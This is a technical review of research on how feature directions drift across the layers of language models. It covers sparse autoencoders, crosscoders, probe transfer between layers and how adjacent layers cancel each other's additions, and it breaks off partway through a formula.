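| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested | 262,735 | 30,000 (the highest-ranked) |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

The two cosines compare the target's decoder direction with those of the layer-7 latent and the MLP latent (layers 21 and 22 in Gemma). In Pythia, a high cosine usually indicated a causal link, but most causal links had lower cosines. When the MLP latent and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70% of triples had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples, but these triples accounted for only 6% of the strong effects. High-cosine triples included a larger share of the strong effects in Gemma, where the 30,000 triples with the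 highest cosine between the MLP latent and the target accounted for 68% of them.

The 88% figure isn't the share of directions that fail to reappear at the next layer. The method ranks triples by how much the two earlier latents together predict the target beyond what each predicts alone. A latent that passes through the layer is already predictable from its earlier counterpart, so it would tend to rank low. One target can also appear in many triples.

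The criterion for a strong effect is lenient as well. The Pythia SAE has 33,024 latents, of which 100 are active on each token, so an average latent is active on 0.3% of tokens. If its activation is 1 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.055. A fall from 1 to 0.89 would then count as strong.

The finding that an MLP latent can change a target whose decoder direction is very different still matters, because decoder directions describe what latents write, while the encoder determines when they are active. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found that the cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder averaged about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma-2-9B and about 0.55 in its early layers, and was much lower in Llama-3.1-8B. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent in a TopK SAE can have the correct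 decoder direction and still almost never be active, because other latents fill the top k places.

### High cosines without working transfer

Decoder directions can also match closely when an SAE doesn't transfer at all. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, which compared separately trained models rather than layers, matched the decoder directions of SAEs trained on each model. In the 64-dimensional toy transformer, at least 98% of latents at the later sites had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine was 0.89. Yet one model's SAE had negative explained variance on another's later activations. Nine versions of Pythia-70m gave similar results, with average best cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers and negative explained variance from the third layer onwards.

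Chance does not explain these matches. In the toy model, the chance level is 0.44, close to the cut-off of 0.5, but fewer than 1% of random latents would pass that cut-off. In Pythia-70m, the chance level is only 0.18.

The paper's explanation is that the decoder directions agree while the encoder reads from a rotated basis. This is incomplete, because if the activations rotate, the directions the decoder needs to write rotate too. The rotations between the Pythia models were indistinguishable from random ones, so the best decoder matches should have been close to chance. One possible cause of the agreement is that the SAEs started from the same random weights. Latents that moved little during training would then match regardless of what the models represented. Repeating the comparison with different starting weights for each SAE would test this.

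Layers of one model are less likely to differ by a random rotation, since each layer adds to the activations it receives, but the result is still a reason to check whether matched latents are active on the same tokens. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between the activations of one SAE's latents on two models was below 0.08 at every site. After the rotation, it rose to between 0.25 and 0.44, so even the corrected directions gave only partial agreement.

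Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, match latents by their activity rather than their decoder directions. They argue that decoder matching works well for consecutive layers but not for distant ones, because the decoders learned to reconstruct different distributions. Their method represents each latent by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by how active it is. To compare a latent from layer A with one from layer B, it takes the layer-A activations at both latents' tokens and calculates how far one weighted set would have to move to match the other.

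All the distances are measured at layer A, so a change of basis between the layers doesn't affect them directly. Cao and colleagues report that this method matches features more accurately than decoder cosine does, for both consecutive and distant layers. Matching a feature by its activity doesn't show whether its direction has stayed the same, but the cosine between its decoder directions at the two layers then measures how far it has rotated. Using decoder cosine to select the pairs as well leaves out features that have rotated a long way, which makes the measured drift too small.

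## Can a single sparse autoencoder serve every layer?

A single SAE trained on activations from every layer of a small language model can reconstruct each layer about as well as an SAE trained on that layer alone. In the multi-layer SAEs that Lawson and colleagues trained, most latents were active at many layers over a large sample of text, but usually at only one layer for a given token.

### One dictionary for the whole model

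A multi-layer SAE has the same architecture as an ordinary SAE but is trained on activations from every layer, with each layer's activation at each token counted as a separate example. A 24-layer model therefore supplies 24 examples per token, none labeled by layer. Each latent has one encoder direction and one decoder direction for the whole model, so the design relies on a feature keeping the same direction at every layer.

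The main experiments used 64 times as many latents as the model has dimensions, with 32 of them active for each activation. The increase in next-token loss is averaged over layers, with one layer's activations replaced at a time.

| Model | Explained variance | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Five Pythia models, 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters | 0.89 to 0.92 | 0.40 to 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.91 | 0.76 |
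| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 0.35 |

An increase of 0.40 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by a third, and an increase of 1.48 lowers it by more than three quarters. To find out how much of the increase comes from sharing a dictionary, Lawson and colleagues compared the multi-layer SAE with their single-layer SAEs for the three smallest Pythia models, and it performed comparably to each layer's own SAE. They left out the last layer because its activations mostly represent the next-token prediction. They trained no single-layer SAEs for Gemma or Llama, so it is unknown how much of the increase in those models comes from sharing.

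A multi-layer SAE saves storage but not training compute. Training one on a billion tokens from 24 layers takes about as much compute as training 24 separate SAEs on a billion tokens each.

### The active layer depends on the token

To measure how a latent's activity is spread over depth, Lawson and colleagues divide its activation at each layer by the sum of its activations at all layers for the same token:

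share of layer l = a(l) / (a(1) + a(2) + … + a(L))

Here a(l) is the latent's activation at layer l, and L is the number of layers. The shares add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over layer numbers. Its variance is zero if the latent is active at only one layer. The same calculation over many tokens gives the variance of the latent's overall distribution.

The following invented example has a 12-layer model and three latents, each active on two tokens. Each latent is equally active at all the layers listed. If all latents together are equally active at every layer, the total variance is 11.9.

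| Latent | Token 1 | Token 2 | Variance for one token | Variance over both tokens | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves with the token | Layers 3 and 4 | Layers 9 and 10 | 0.25 | 9.25 | 78% |
| Persists | Layers 3 to 10 | Layers 3 to 10 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 44% |
| Stays at one depth | Layers 3 and 4 | Layers 3 and 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2% |

For the latent that moves, the variance for one token is 3% of the variance over both tokens, compared with 100% for the other two latents.

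The real latents mostly resembled the one that moves between layers. Over 10 million tokens, the average variance of a latent's overall distribution was 54 to 88% of the total variance, depending on the model. The average variance for a single token was about 1 to 10% of the latent's overall variance. The paper describes this gap as about two orders of magnitude, which matches the 1% end of that range.

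The researchers had expected latents to stay active instead. The variation between tokens could arise partly because the model computes the same property at different depths. A latent for French text, for instance, could become active at an early layer for a French word but at a much later layer for a name that only the context shows to be French.

That doesn't explain why the latent soon becomes inactive again. Later layers may overwrite the feature, or its direction may drift away from the latent's encoder direction. The SAE's TopK rule could also be responsible, since it sets the latent to zero when 32 others have larger values, even if the feature is still present.

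If a feature's direction drifts across layers, a multi-layer SAE might also learn several latents for it, each covering a few layers. Lawson and colleagues looked for such duplicates by measuring the cosine between every pair of decoder directions. They also built artificial dictionaries containing one noisy copy of each direction per layer. The copies produced a second peak at a cosine of about 0.5, which the real dictionaries lacked, so the real dictionaries probably don't contain many nearly parallel duplicates. But the test would miss duplicates of a feature that had rotated a long way, because their cosines would be low.

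### Correcting for basis drift with the tuned lens

Lawson and colleagues tested whether basis drift caused the latents' single-layer activity. To put all activations in a more similar basis, they applied each layer's tuned-lens map before the encoder and its inverse after the decoder. If drift had obscured persistent features, latents should then have stayed active over more layers.

The overall pattern remained. For a single token, activity was spread across somewhat more layers, but most latents were still active at only a few. Over many tokens, latents became less spread out across layers, with a variance of 37 to 41% of the total. This drop in overall variance would raise the ratio of single-token to overall variance even if single-token variance had not changed, so the higher ratio is weak evidence that features persisted for longer.

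The reconstruction results are also hard to interpret.

| Model | Explained variance, standard | Explained variance, tuned lens | Increase in loss, standard | Increase in loss, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.43 | −0.08 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

Explained variance rose in all three models, but the researchers measured it in the transformed space, before applying the inverse map. If the map shrinks a coordinate to a tenth of its size, an error in that coordinate adds only a hundredth as much squared error. The inverse map then restores the error to its original size before it reaches the model. This may be why the loss increase doubled in Pythia-410M even though explained variance improved.

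The experiment rules out the simplest version of the drift explanation, in which features persist and the tuned lens can align their directions. Other forms of basis drift are still possible, because a map trained on final predictions isn't trained to align content that those predictions don't depend on. The tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also barely changed the token directions in early layers.

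The single-layer SAEs give a more direct reason to doubt the correction, because an SAE trained at one layer of Pythia-70M worked worse at the others when the tuned lens was applied during both training and testing. It should have worked better if the lens had put the layers into a common basis. The lens therefore failed to align the layers in the way an SAE needs, and the persistence of single-layer activity is weak evidence of how much drift there was.

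### Designs that make other assumptions about drift

Other designs relax the assumption that a feature has one direction for the whole model.

| Design | What the encoder reads | Decoder directions of one latent | Assumption about drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | One layer at a time | The same at every layer | A feature keeps its direction throughout the model |
| Layer-group SAE | One layer at a time | The same within a group of layers | A feature keeps its direction within the group |
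| Crosscoder | All layers together | A separate one for each layer | A feature can change direction at any layer |
| ReSAE | What an earlier layer doesn't predict | One, for its own layer | One linear map converts all earlier content to the later layer's basis |

### One SAE for each group of similar layers

In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) group layers by the average angle between their activations at the same token. Starting with every layer in its own group, they repeatedly merge the two groups with the smallest angle between their most distant layers. They then train one SAE per group.

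The published averages imply that the closest pair of neighbouring layers was about 34 degrees apart in Pythia-160M, 28 in Pythia-410M and 25 in Pythia-1B. The most distant pairs were 81 to 86 degrees apart, almost perpendicular. These figures exclude the final layer, which behaved so differently that it needed its own SAE.

The researchers choose the number of groups by averaging the largest angle within each group. Reconstruction deteriorated faster once this average passed 36 degrees, so they use the fewest groups that keep it below that point, and the resulting groups are small.

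| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers grouped | 11 | 23 | 15 |
| Groups | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Layers in the largest group | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.108 | 0.138 | 0.182 |
| Relative increase in next-token loss | 6.0% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Training compute saved | 42.5% | 53.3% | 53.7% |

Compared with full-sized SAEs for every layer, grouping layers raised unexplained variance by about 0.015 and the loss by about 0.6 percentage points. But in all three models, the group SAEs did better than smaller SAEs trained for every layer with the same reduced budget, with 0.006 to 0.008 less unexplained variance and a smaller increase in loss.

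Measuring angles brought only a small benefit. Evenly sized groups had 0.006 to 0.007 more unexplained variance than the angle-based ones, and in Pythia-160M they increased the loss less (5.4%). Keeping groups small seems to matter more than their exact boundaries.

Ghilardi and colleagues found that a single SAE for all layers gave the worst reconstruction, which seems to contradict Lawson and colleagues. The difference may come from the amount of training data per layer. Ghilardi and colleagues trained every SAE on a billion activations in total, so an SAE shared by 23 layers received only about 43 million from each. Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAE received a billion from each layer and had a dictionary four times as large.

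*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) also shares one dictionary across layers, but reconstructs only one layer per token. A small router chooses this layer from the middle half of the model. In Llama-3.2-1B, with 64 active latents, the method found 22.5% more interpretable features than an SAE trained only on layer 11. Choosing layers at random sometimes found even more, so much of the gain may come from using a variety of layers. The method also avoids the hardest part of layer transfer, because it never reconstructs the layers a token isn't routed to.

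### Crosscoders

A crosscoder reads several layers at once and reconstructs all of them from one set of latent activations. For latent i, with encoder weights e(i,l) and decoder direction d(i,l) at layer l, it works as follows:

1. Compute e(i,l)·x(l) at every layer, add up the results and add an offset.
2. Set negative values to zero to get the latent's activation a(i).
3. Reconstruct each layer as x̂(l) = a(1)d(1,l) + a(2)d(2,l) + … plus a constant vector for that layer.

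A crosscoder latent has one activation per token but a different direction at each layer. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) treats two layers as sharing a feature if it is active on the same data at both. A multi-layer SAE also requires the feature to have the same direction at both layers.

"Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing" compares a crosscoder trained on all layers of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which combined reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. This suggests that the separate SAEs use many latents to represent content that several layers share. But at large training budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss.

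A latent's decoder vector can change in both length and direction from layer to layer. Most latents had their longest decoder vector at one layer and shorter ones before and after it, often with a gradual decline. Lindsey and colleagues compared each latent's directions between layers and found that most were much more stable than expected by chance but still drifted substantially, even where the decoder vectors remained long. Some latents kept nearly the same direction wherever they were strong, while others persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. The researchers call these results preliminary and show plots for individual latents but no average cosine similarity.

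The researchers used a second crosscoder to compare the residual stream entering an MLP with the MLP's output. For latents with substantial decoder vectors in both, the two directions had a weak positive relationship on average, but it varied widely. The researchers suggest that MLPs pass on many features with the same meaning but in a different direction, which would be one cause of drift.

However, changes in a crosscoder's decoder direction can overstate drift. Suppose a feature's direction is (1, 0) at an early layer, and a later layer adds (0, 1) whenever the feature is present. The crosscoder's best direction at the later layer is parallel to (1, 1). Its cosine with the early direction is 0.71, although the original (1, 0) component is still there and a probe for the early direction would still work.

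### Which layers do crosscoder latents depend on?

A latent with long decoder vectors at many layers may detect its feature at only some of them. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas et al., 2026) measures how much each latent depends on each layer, using crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of four models, including Gemma 2 2B. It sets one layer's input to zero and records the relative change in the latent's activation. Functional coherence is the sum of these changes divided by the largest one. If zeroing three of the layers, one at a time, changes the activation by 80%, 60% and 20%, and zeroing any of the other five has no effect, the functional coherence is 1.6 / 0.8 = 2.

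In Pythia-410M, the average functional coherence was about 2 out of a possible 8, while the same ratio calculated from decoder vector lengths was above 7. A typical latent therefore wrote to all eight layers, but its activation depended on about two.

The paper treats low functional coherence as a failure to learn cross-layer features. But it could also result from features that persist across layers, because reading such a feature at one or two layers is enough to reconstruct it at all eight.

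Demou and colleagues tried to make latents depend on more layers by tying each latent's weights across layers and randomly hiding 5% of the layer inputs during training. They then tested how well the latents could classify text, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| Method | Average F1 score, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Single-layer SAEs | 65 to 66 |
| Standard crosscoder | 47 to 68 |
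| Tied weights | 74 to 82 |
| Tied weights and hidden layers | 68 to 74 |

Tying the weights gave the best scores for detecting useful properties, but left functional coherence, a measure of how many layers a latent depends on, at about 2 in Pythia-410M. Also hiding layers doubled the coherence but lowered the scores. Latents that depend on more layers therefore don't necessarily detect useful properties better.

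Crosscoders are now available for larger models. McDougall and colleagues released crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 for four layers of every Gemma 3 model, at depths from 25 to 85%. Each latent reads from one of these layers and writes to that layer and the later ones. In the 27-billion-parameter model, which has 62 layers, the four are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. The cosine similarities between each latent's decoder directions at these layers would show how much the directions change across most of the model.

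### Removing what earlier layers predict

*ReSAE* keeps a separate dictionary for each selected layer, trained only on what a linear map from an earlier layer fails to predict. If the map has matrix A and constant c, the later SAE's target is:

remainder = x(later) − A·x(earlier) − c

The method reconstructs the later layer by applying the same map, A, to the earlier layer's reconstruction and adding the reconstructed remainder. A latent from the earlier layer with decoder direction d therefore contributes along A·d at the later layer. Like the fitted maps between layers of GPT-2, the map A mixes rotation with new content that later layers add.

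In Gemma-2-9B, the map explained much of the later layer's variance, but less as the gap between the layers grew. The tests covered layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, and Gemma layers between 2 and 26 at intervals of four, six or eight. The baselines in each model were ordinary SAEs trained on the same layers.

| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: explained variance | 0.82 to 0.90 | 0.78 to 0.86 |
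| Pythia: average cosine with the most similar latent, 80 active latents | 0.222 | 0.189 |
| Gemma: increase in loss with all selected layers replaced | 1.59 to 2.37 | 0.74 to 1.09 |
| Gemma: probe accuracy using one latent, layers four apart | 0.786 | 0.840 |

ReSAE explained less variance in Pythia than ordinary SAEs did, but it preserved the model's predictions better when every SAE received activations from an unmodified run. With 320 active latents per layer, the loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the model itself. When the reconstructions passed through the model one after another, so that later SAEs received the errors of earlier ones, ReSAE did better than ordinary SAEs with 160 or 320 active latents but worse with very few.

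In Gemma, ReSAE roughly halved the damage from sequential replacement, but it remained large. The typical probability of the correct token fell to between a third and a half of its normal value with ReSAE, and to 9 to 20% of it with ordinary SAEs.

Part of ReSAE's advantage may come from using more active latents for each reconstruction. It reconstructs Pythia's layer 18 using the codes for layers 0, 6 and 12 as well as 18, so it can use four times as many active latents as an ordinary SAE at that layer. A comparison with the same total number of active latents per reconstruction would show how much of the improvement comes from removing shared content.

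ReSAE's latents were also less suitable for some interventions. In one test on Pythia, the researchers removed latents linked to a misleading cue so that a classifier would rely on the correct property instead. When they removed latents from all four layers together, ordinary SAEs did better at every sparsity level. The paper suggests that removing ReSAE's latents from several layers can also remove information the classifier needs.

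## What does the rate of decay reveal about how the basis changes?

How similarity falls with distance between layers depends on how a concept's direction turns from one layer to the next. Suppose the directions at adjacent layers have a cosine of 0.95, or an angle of 18 degrees. If each layer turns the direction towards a new random direction, the cosines multiply, and the cosine after five layers is 0.95⁵ = 0.77. If each layer turns it further in the same plane, the angles add up to 91 degrees after five layers, and the cosine is about zero.

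Two other patterns are plausible. In one, part of the direction never changes. If this fixed part makes up a share f of the direction's squared length, and the rest turns randomly with a cosine of r per layer, then after k layers

cosine = f + (1 − f) × rᵏ

which can't fall below f. In the other, the direction stays the same within a layer block and turns sharply at the boundary. The table compares the four patterns, all with an average adjacent cosine of 0.95. The fixed part makes up 60% of the squared length, and the blocks are ten layers long, with a cosine of 0.5 across each boundary.

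| Pattern | 1 layer apart | 2 layers | 5 layers | 10 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random directions | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Steady turn in one plane | 0.95 | 0.81 | −0.02 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fixed part | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Layer blocks, average over all pairs | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Comparing the cosines at distances of one and two layers is enough to tell a steady turn from a random one. Between those distances, the shortfall from 1 doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 with random turning and nearly quadruples with a steady turn. A fixed part only becomes obvious at longer distances. Layer blocks barely show in the averages, because their row stays close to the first row for five layers. They are clear in the full matrix, where two layers five apart have a cosine of 1 if they are in the same block and 0.5 if they aren't.

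### Smooth drift can look like a layer block

Layers can appear to form a block in probe scores even when the direction turns at a constant rate. The next table shows the transfer formula's results for a probe whose covariance-weighted cosine falls by 5% per layer. D is the best probe's separation at the test layer.

| Layers apart | Weighted cosine | AUROC if D = 3 | AUROC if D = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
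| 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

For the easier property (D = 6), transfer is almost perfect for ten layers and then deteriorates, although nothing special happens at the tenth layer. The edge of such an apparent block moves with the probe's training layer, unlike a real boundary, which stays at the same layer. Correlations don't saturate in this way, because a transferred regression probe's correlation is proportional to the weighted cosine. Saturation therefore doesn't explain the late block of preference probes in Gemma-3-27B.

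### Tests that separate the causes of decay

A falling score can have several causes, which three corrections help distinguish. The second correction uses a map between the two layers that is fitted without any examples of the concept the probe detects.

| Cause of the lower score | Refit the threshold | Fit a map on other concepts | Train a native probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved mean or scale | Restores it | Restores it | Restores it |
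| Rotation shared by all concepts | No effect | Restores it | Restores it |
| Change specific to this concept | No effect | Little effect | Restores it |
| Lost information | No effect | Little effect | Doesn't restore it |

Several causes can contribute at once, and the corrections then show roughly how much of the loss each one explains. Suppose a probe's accuracy drops from 0.95 at its own layer to 0.62 at a later one. A new threshold raises it to 0.70, a fitted map to 0.85 and a probe trained at the later layer to 0.93. Of the 0.33 loss, about 0.08 comes from the threshold, 0.15 from a shared rotation, 0.08 from a change specific to the concept and 0.02 from information that linear probes can no longer read.

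Testing the map on held-out concepts is essential, because a flexible map can fit the activations well and still transfer probes poorly. When Alpman and Altun moved probes between models, regression and neural network maps matched the activations of up to 20,000 sentences more closely than a rotation did, but the probes performed worse than they did with the rotation. These maps shrank some directions much more than others, which distorted the directions that the probes needed by a factor of three to seven.

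A direct map is also safer than a chain of maps. Alpman and Altun mapped one model to another through a third, fitting each rotation on different sentences. The typical chain kept 96 to 99.9% of a direct map's above-chance AUROC, but the worst kept only 47%. Chaining maps between adjacent layers could cause similar failures.

The map should also be fitted to the activations. The tuned lens, which is fitted to the model's final predictions, made SAE transfer in Pythia-70M worse.

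### A rotation shared by mathematical concepts

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) provides the most direct test of a shared rotation. It covers 201 mathematical concepts, including structures such as groups and trees and techniques such as proof by induction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept, and Gangloff ran them through four other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three are reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is the base model of one of them.

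At each layer, a concept's vector is the average activation at the last token of its texts, minus the average over all concepts. When Gangloff instead subtracted the average for a single set of general texts, the vectors of different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.84, because they all shared a large component. Comparing those vectors between layers would mostly measure drift in that shared component.

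The vectors distinguished a concept's texts from the others about equally well through most of each model. The average AUROC rose over the first quarter of the layers and then stayed between 0.72 and 0.79 up to the second-to-last layer. Each concept's direction still changed from layer to layer. The cosine between its vectors was 0.88 to 0.90 at adjacent layers and decayed with distance over about 10 to 11 layers.

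Gangloff also built 20 pseudo-concepts, each from 90 texts drawn at random from all the topics. Their vectors drifted at the same rate, so the drift isn't specific to mathematical concepts. It seems to affect whatever distinguishes one set of texts from another.

The relations between concepts hardly changed. Gangloff calculated the similarity of every pair of concepts at each layer, and these similarities had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 between layers. A rotation shared by all the concept directions would explain how their relations can persist while the directions drift. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A quarter turn changes them to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), which have the same cosine similarity, although each vector is now perpendicular to its original direction.

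To test this, Gangloff fitted a linear map between two layers using 75% of the concepts, restricting it to a rotation or reflection within the space spanned by the concept vectors. Gangloff then used the map to predict the vectors of the other 25% at the second layer, and compared its accuracy with that of leaving the vectors unchanged.

| Distance between layers | Cosine without a map | Cosine with the fitted map |
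|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| 4 layers | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.79 to 0.91 |

The map improved the predictions in all four models. Between layers four apart, it closed roughly half of the gap to a perfect cosine of 1, if the ends of the two ranges belong to the same models. This could make a large difference to an SAE, because the squared cosine is the maximum fraction of a feature's variance that a latent can explain. That limit would rise from 34–62% to 62–83%.

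The remaining gap may not be specific to individual concepts. The map was fitted on at most about 150 concepts in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the fit couldn't determine how to rotate directions in the held-out vectors that were absent from all of the fitted concepts' vectors. Fitting on more concepts might reveal a larger shared rotation.

It is also unclear whether the stable relations involve mathematics or vocabulary. Gangloff found that simple word statistics separated the concepts with an AUROC of 0.98, better than the models' vectors did. These statistics also accounted for everything the vectors captured about how closely two concepts are related. The models may therefore preserve which texts use similar words, and the same test could give a different result for properties that don't depend on vocabulary.

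### Comparing the decay with the geometric prediction

The measured decay is much closer to what random turning would produce than to what a steady turn in one plane would produce. The next table shows the cosine predicted for layers four apart, based on the lowest and highest cosines for adjacent layers.

| Cosine one layer apart | Predicted four layers apart, fresh random directions | Predicted four layers apart, steady turn |
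|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.57 | −0.47 |
| 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

The measured cosines ranged from 0.58 to 0.79. The lower end almost equals the geometric prediction of 0.57. The upper end is somewhat below the prediction of 0.85, as it would be if successive layers tended to keep turning in the same direction. But we cannot check the prediction for each model, because Gangloff gives ranges over the four models instead of a curve for each one, and the model with the highest cosine between layers one apart may not have the highest between layers four apart.

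The longer decay is harder to compare because Gangloff doesn't say how far the cosine has fallen after "10–11 layers". If it has fallen to 0.37, a common definition of decay length, geometric decay by a factor of 0.88 to 0.90 per layer would take about 8 to 9.5 layers. The measured decay would then be slightly slower than predicted, which could mean that the vectors have a small fixed part.

The cosines fell into three blocks in every model, with boundaries at about 25% and 70% of the depth. A constant rate of random turning would not produce such boundaries, so the geometric curve can only be an approximation. The first boundary is close to where AUROC stops rising, so it may partly mark where the concept vectors become well formed. AUROC doesn't change noticeably near the second boundary, so that boundary is better evidence of a change of basis.

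Tools may not transfer over more layers in deeper models. The block boundaries were at the same relative depths in models with 28 and 64 layers, which suggests that deeper models have longer blocks. But the decay length seems to have been a similar number of layers in both, even though ten layers are 36% of the smaller model and only 16% of the larger one. If so, a direction drifts by about the same amount per layer in a deeper model. The range in the held-out test was wider, 0.87 to 0.96, so directions may drift more slowly in the 64-layer model.

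### Noise can imitate drift

Any direction estimated from a limited number of texts contains sampling noise. The noise ceiling, R, is the cosine to expect between two estimates of the same direction at the same layer, each from a different sample of texts. If researchers also use different texts at each layer, then

measured cosine = R × true cosine

For example, suppose that R is 0.82 and the true cosine is 0.89 per layer. The measured cosine is then 0.73 between adjacent layers and 0.51 between layers four apart. Extrapolating geometrically from 0.73 would give 0.73⁴ = 0.28 at four layers, so the measured curve would appear to level off, as if part of the direction were fixed. This apparent leveling off comes entirely from noise.

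Without a noise ceiling, a decay curve can't show how far a direction has turned or whether part of it is fixed. It also can't establish that layers form blocks, because noise may vary with depth. If early layers give noisier estimates, cosines with directions from those layers will be lower even if the true direction never changes.

Gangloff reports that vectors from two halves of a concept's texts had a reliability of about 0.70 in the middle layers. If this is the cosine between the two halves, the ceiling for vectors from all the texts is 2 × 0.70 / (1 + 0.70) = 0.82. The measured cosines between adjacent layers, 0.88 to 0.90, can exceed this ceiling because every layer processed the same texts, so the vectors at both layers contain much of the same noise.

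The pseudo-concepts contain only sampling noise, and they drifted at the same rate as the real concepts. If the noise in a real concept's vector also drifts at that rate, the concept's true direction must drift at about the same rate, since the whole vector does.

The stable relations and the success of the map are less certain because, as Gangloff cautions, noise shared across layers can inflate both. If the texts about one concept happen to mention graphs often, that concept will look similar to graph concepts at every layer. Using half of the texts at one layer and the other half at the next would remove this effect.

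### Directions for risk-taking

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) found faster drift. The researchers searched four chat models, with 28 to 34 layers, for directions that change how willing a model says it is to take risks, or how much risk it takes in simple gambling games. They used nine methods from four families: instructions for a game, the model's own choices in it, descriptions of people who take risks, and general personality profiles.

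In all four models, the absolute cosine between a direction and its own version two layers away was about 0.5, and at eight layers it was close to the level for unrelated directions. This is consistent with the direction turning in a new random way every two layers, which would give an absolute cosine of about 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06 at eight layers. If the direction had turned steadily in one plane, by 60 degrees every two layers, it would have turned 240 degrees by then, and the absolute cosine would have returned to 0.5.

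The exception was a method that prompts the model to answer as a bold, risk-seeking character and averages the activations over its responses, whereas most of the other methods use only the last token of the prompt. The direction it found at one layer still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 with the direction it found 14 to 16 layers away. Part of the direction could be fixed across layers, or the whole direction could be turning slowly at random, since a cosine of 0.95 between adjacent layers would fall to about 0.46 (0.95¹⁵) over 15 layers. The cosines at shorter distances would distinguish the two explanations.

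Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the directions rotate while the relations between them stay the same. Within a layer, the families that two methods belong to explained 60% of the variation in the absolute cosine between their directions. The layer's relative depth explained another 4.5%, and the model explained less than 1%.

Part of this stability would occur without a shared rotation. Directions that changed what the model said about itself were nearly perpendicular, at every depth, to those that changed its choices. But in thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, even if each one rotates independently. Similar directions are a better test, and the similarity between directions from the same family of methods did change, rising over the first half of the model and then levelling off.

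The researchers also found that averaging the absolute cosines from each layer gave a result that differed by a factor of about eight from averaging each direction over the layers and then taking one cosine. They attribute this difference to the rotation, but a shared rotation doesn't have to cause one. Suppose two directions are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) at one layer and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) at another. Their cosine is 0.6 at both layers, and so is the cosine of their averages. Some of the difference may come from the absolute values, which prevent positive and negative cosines from cancelling.

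### Adjacent layers that cancel each other

In many models, each layer's change depends on the change before it, whereas random turning assumes the two are independent. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's additions to the residual stream in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.

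Patrawala and colleagues measured the cosine between the vectors that different layers add, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. For adjacent layers it was typically −0.15 to −0.3 and went as low as −0.4, mostly in the first two thirds of the model. Vectors from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. For two independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a cosine below −0.1 would be a six-standard-deviation event.

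The cancellation is a response to what the previous layer wrote. When the researchers scaled up one layer's addition, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and the relationship was nearly linear. The models learn this cancellation during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent cancellation after 5% of training, but it had begun to appear after 21%.

The next layer removes some of what the previous layer added and increases other parts. The researchers took the 50 directions that made up the largest part of the previous layer's addition and calculated the next layer's response along each. The responses formed two groups. In one, the next layer removed about as much as the previous layer had added. In the other, it added about half as much again.

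This kind of cancellation should make long-range drift slower than adjacent layers suggest. Suppose every layer adds a vector of the same length, and only adjacent additions are correlated, with a cosine of −0.2. After k layers, the squared distance that the residual stream has moved, in units of one layer's squared movement, is

k − 0.4 × (k − 1)

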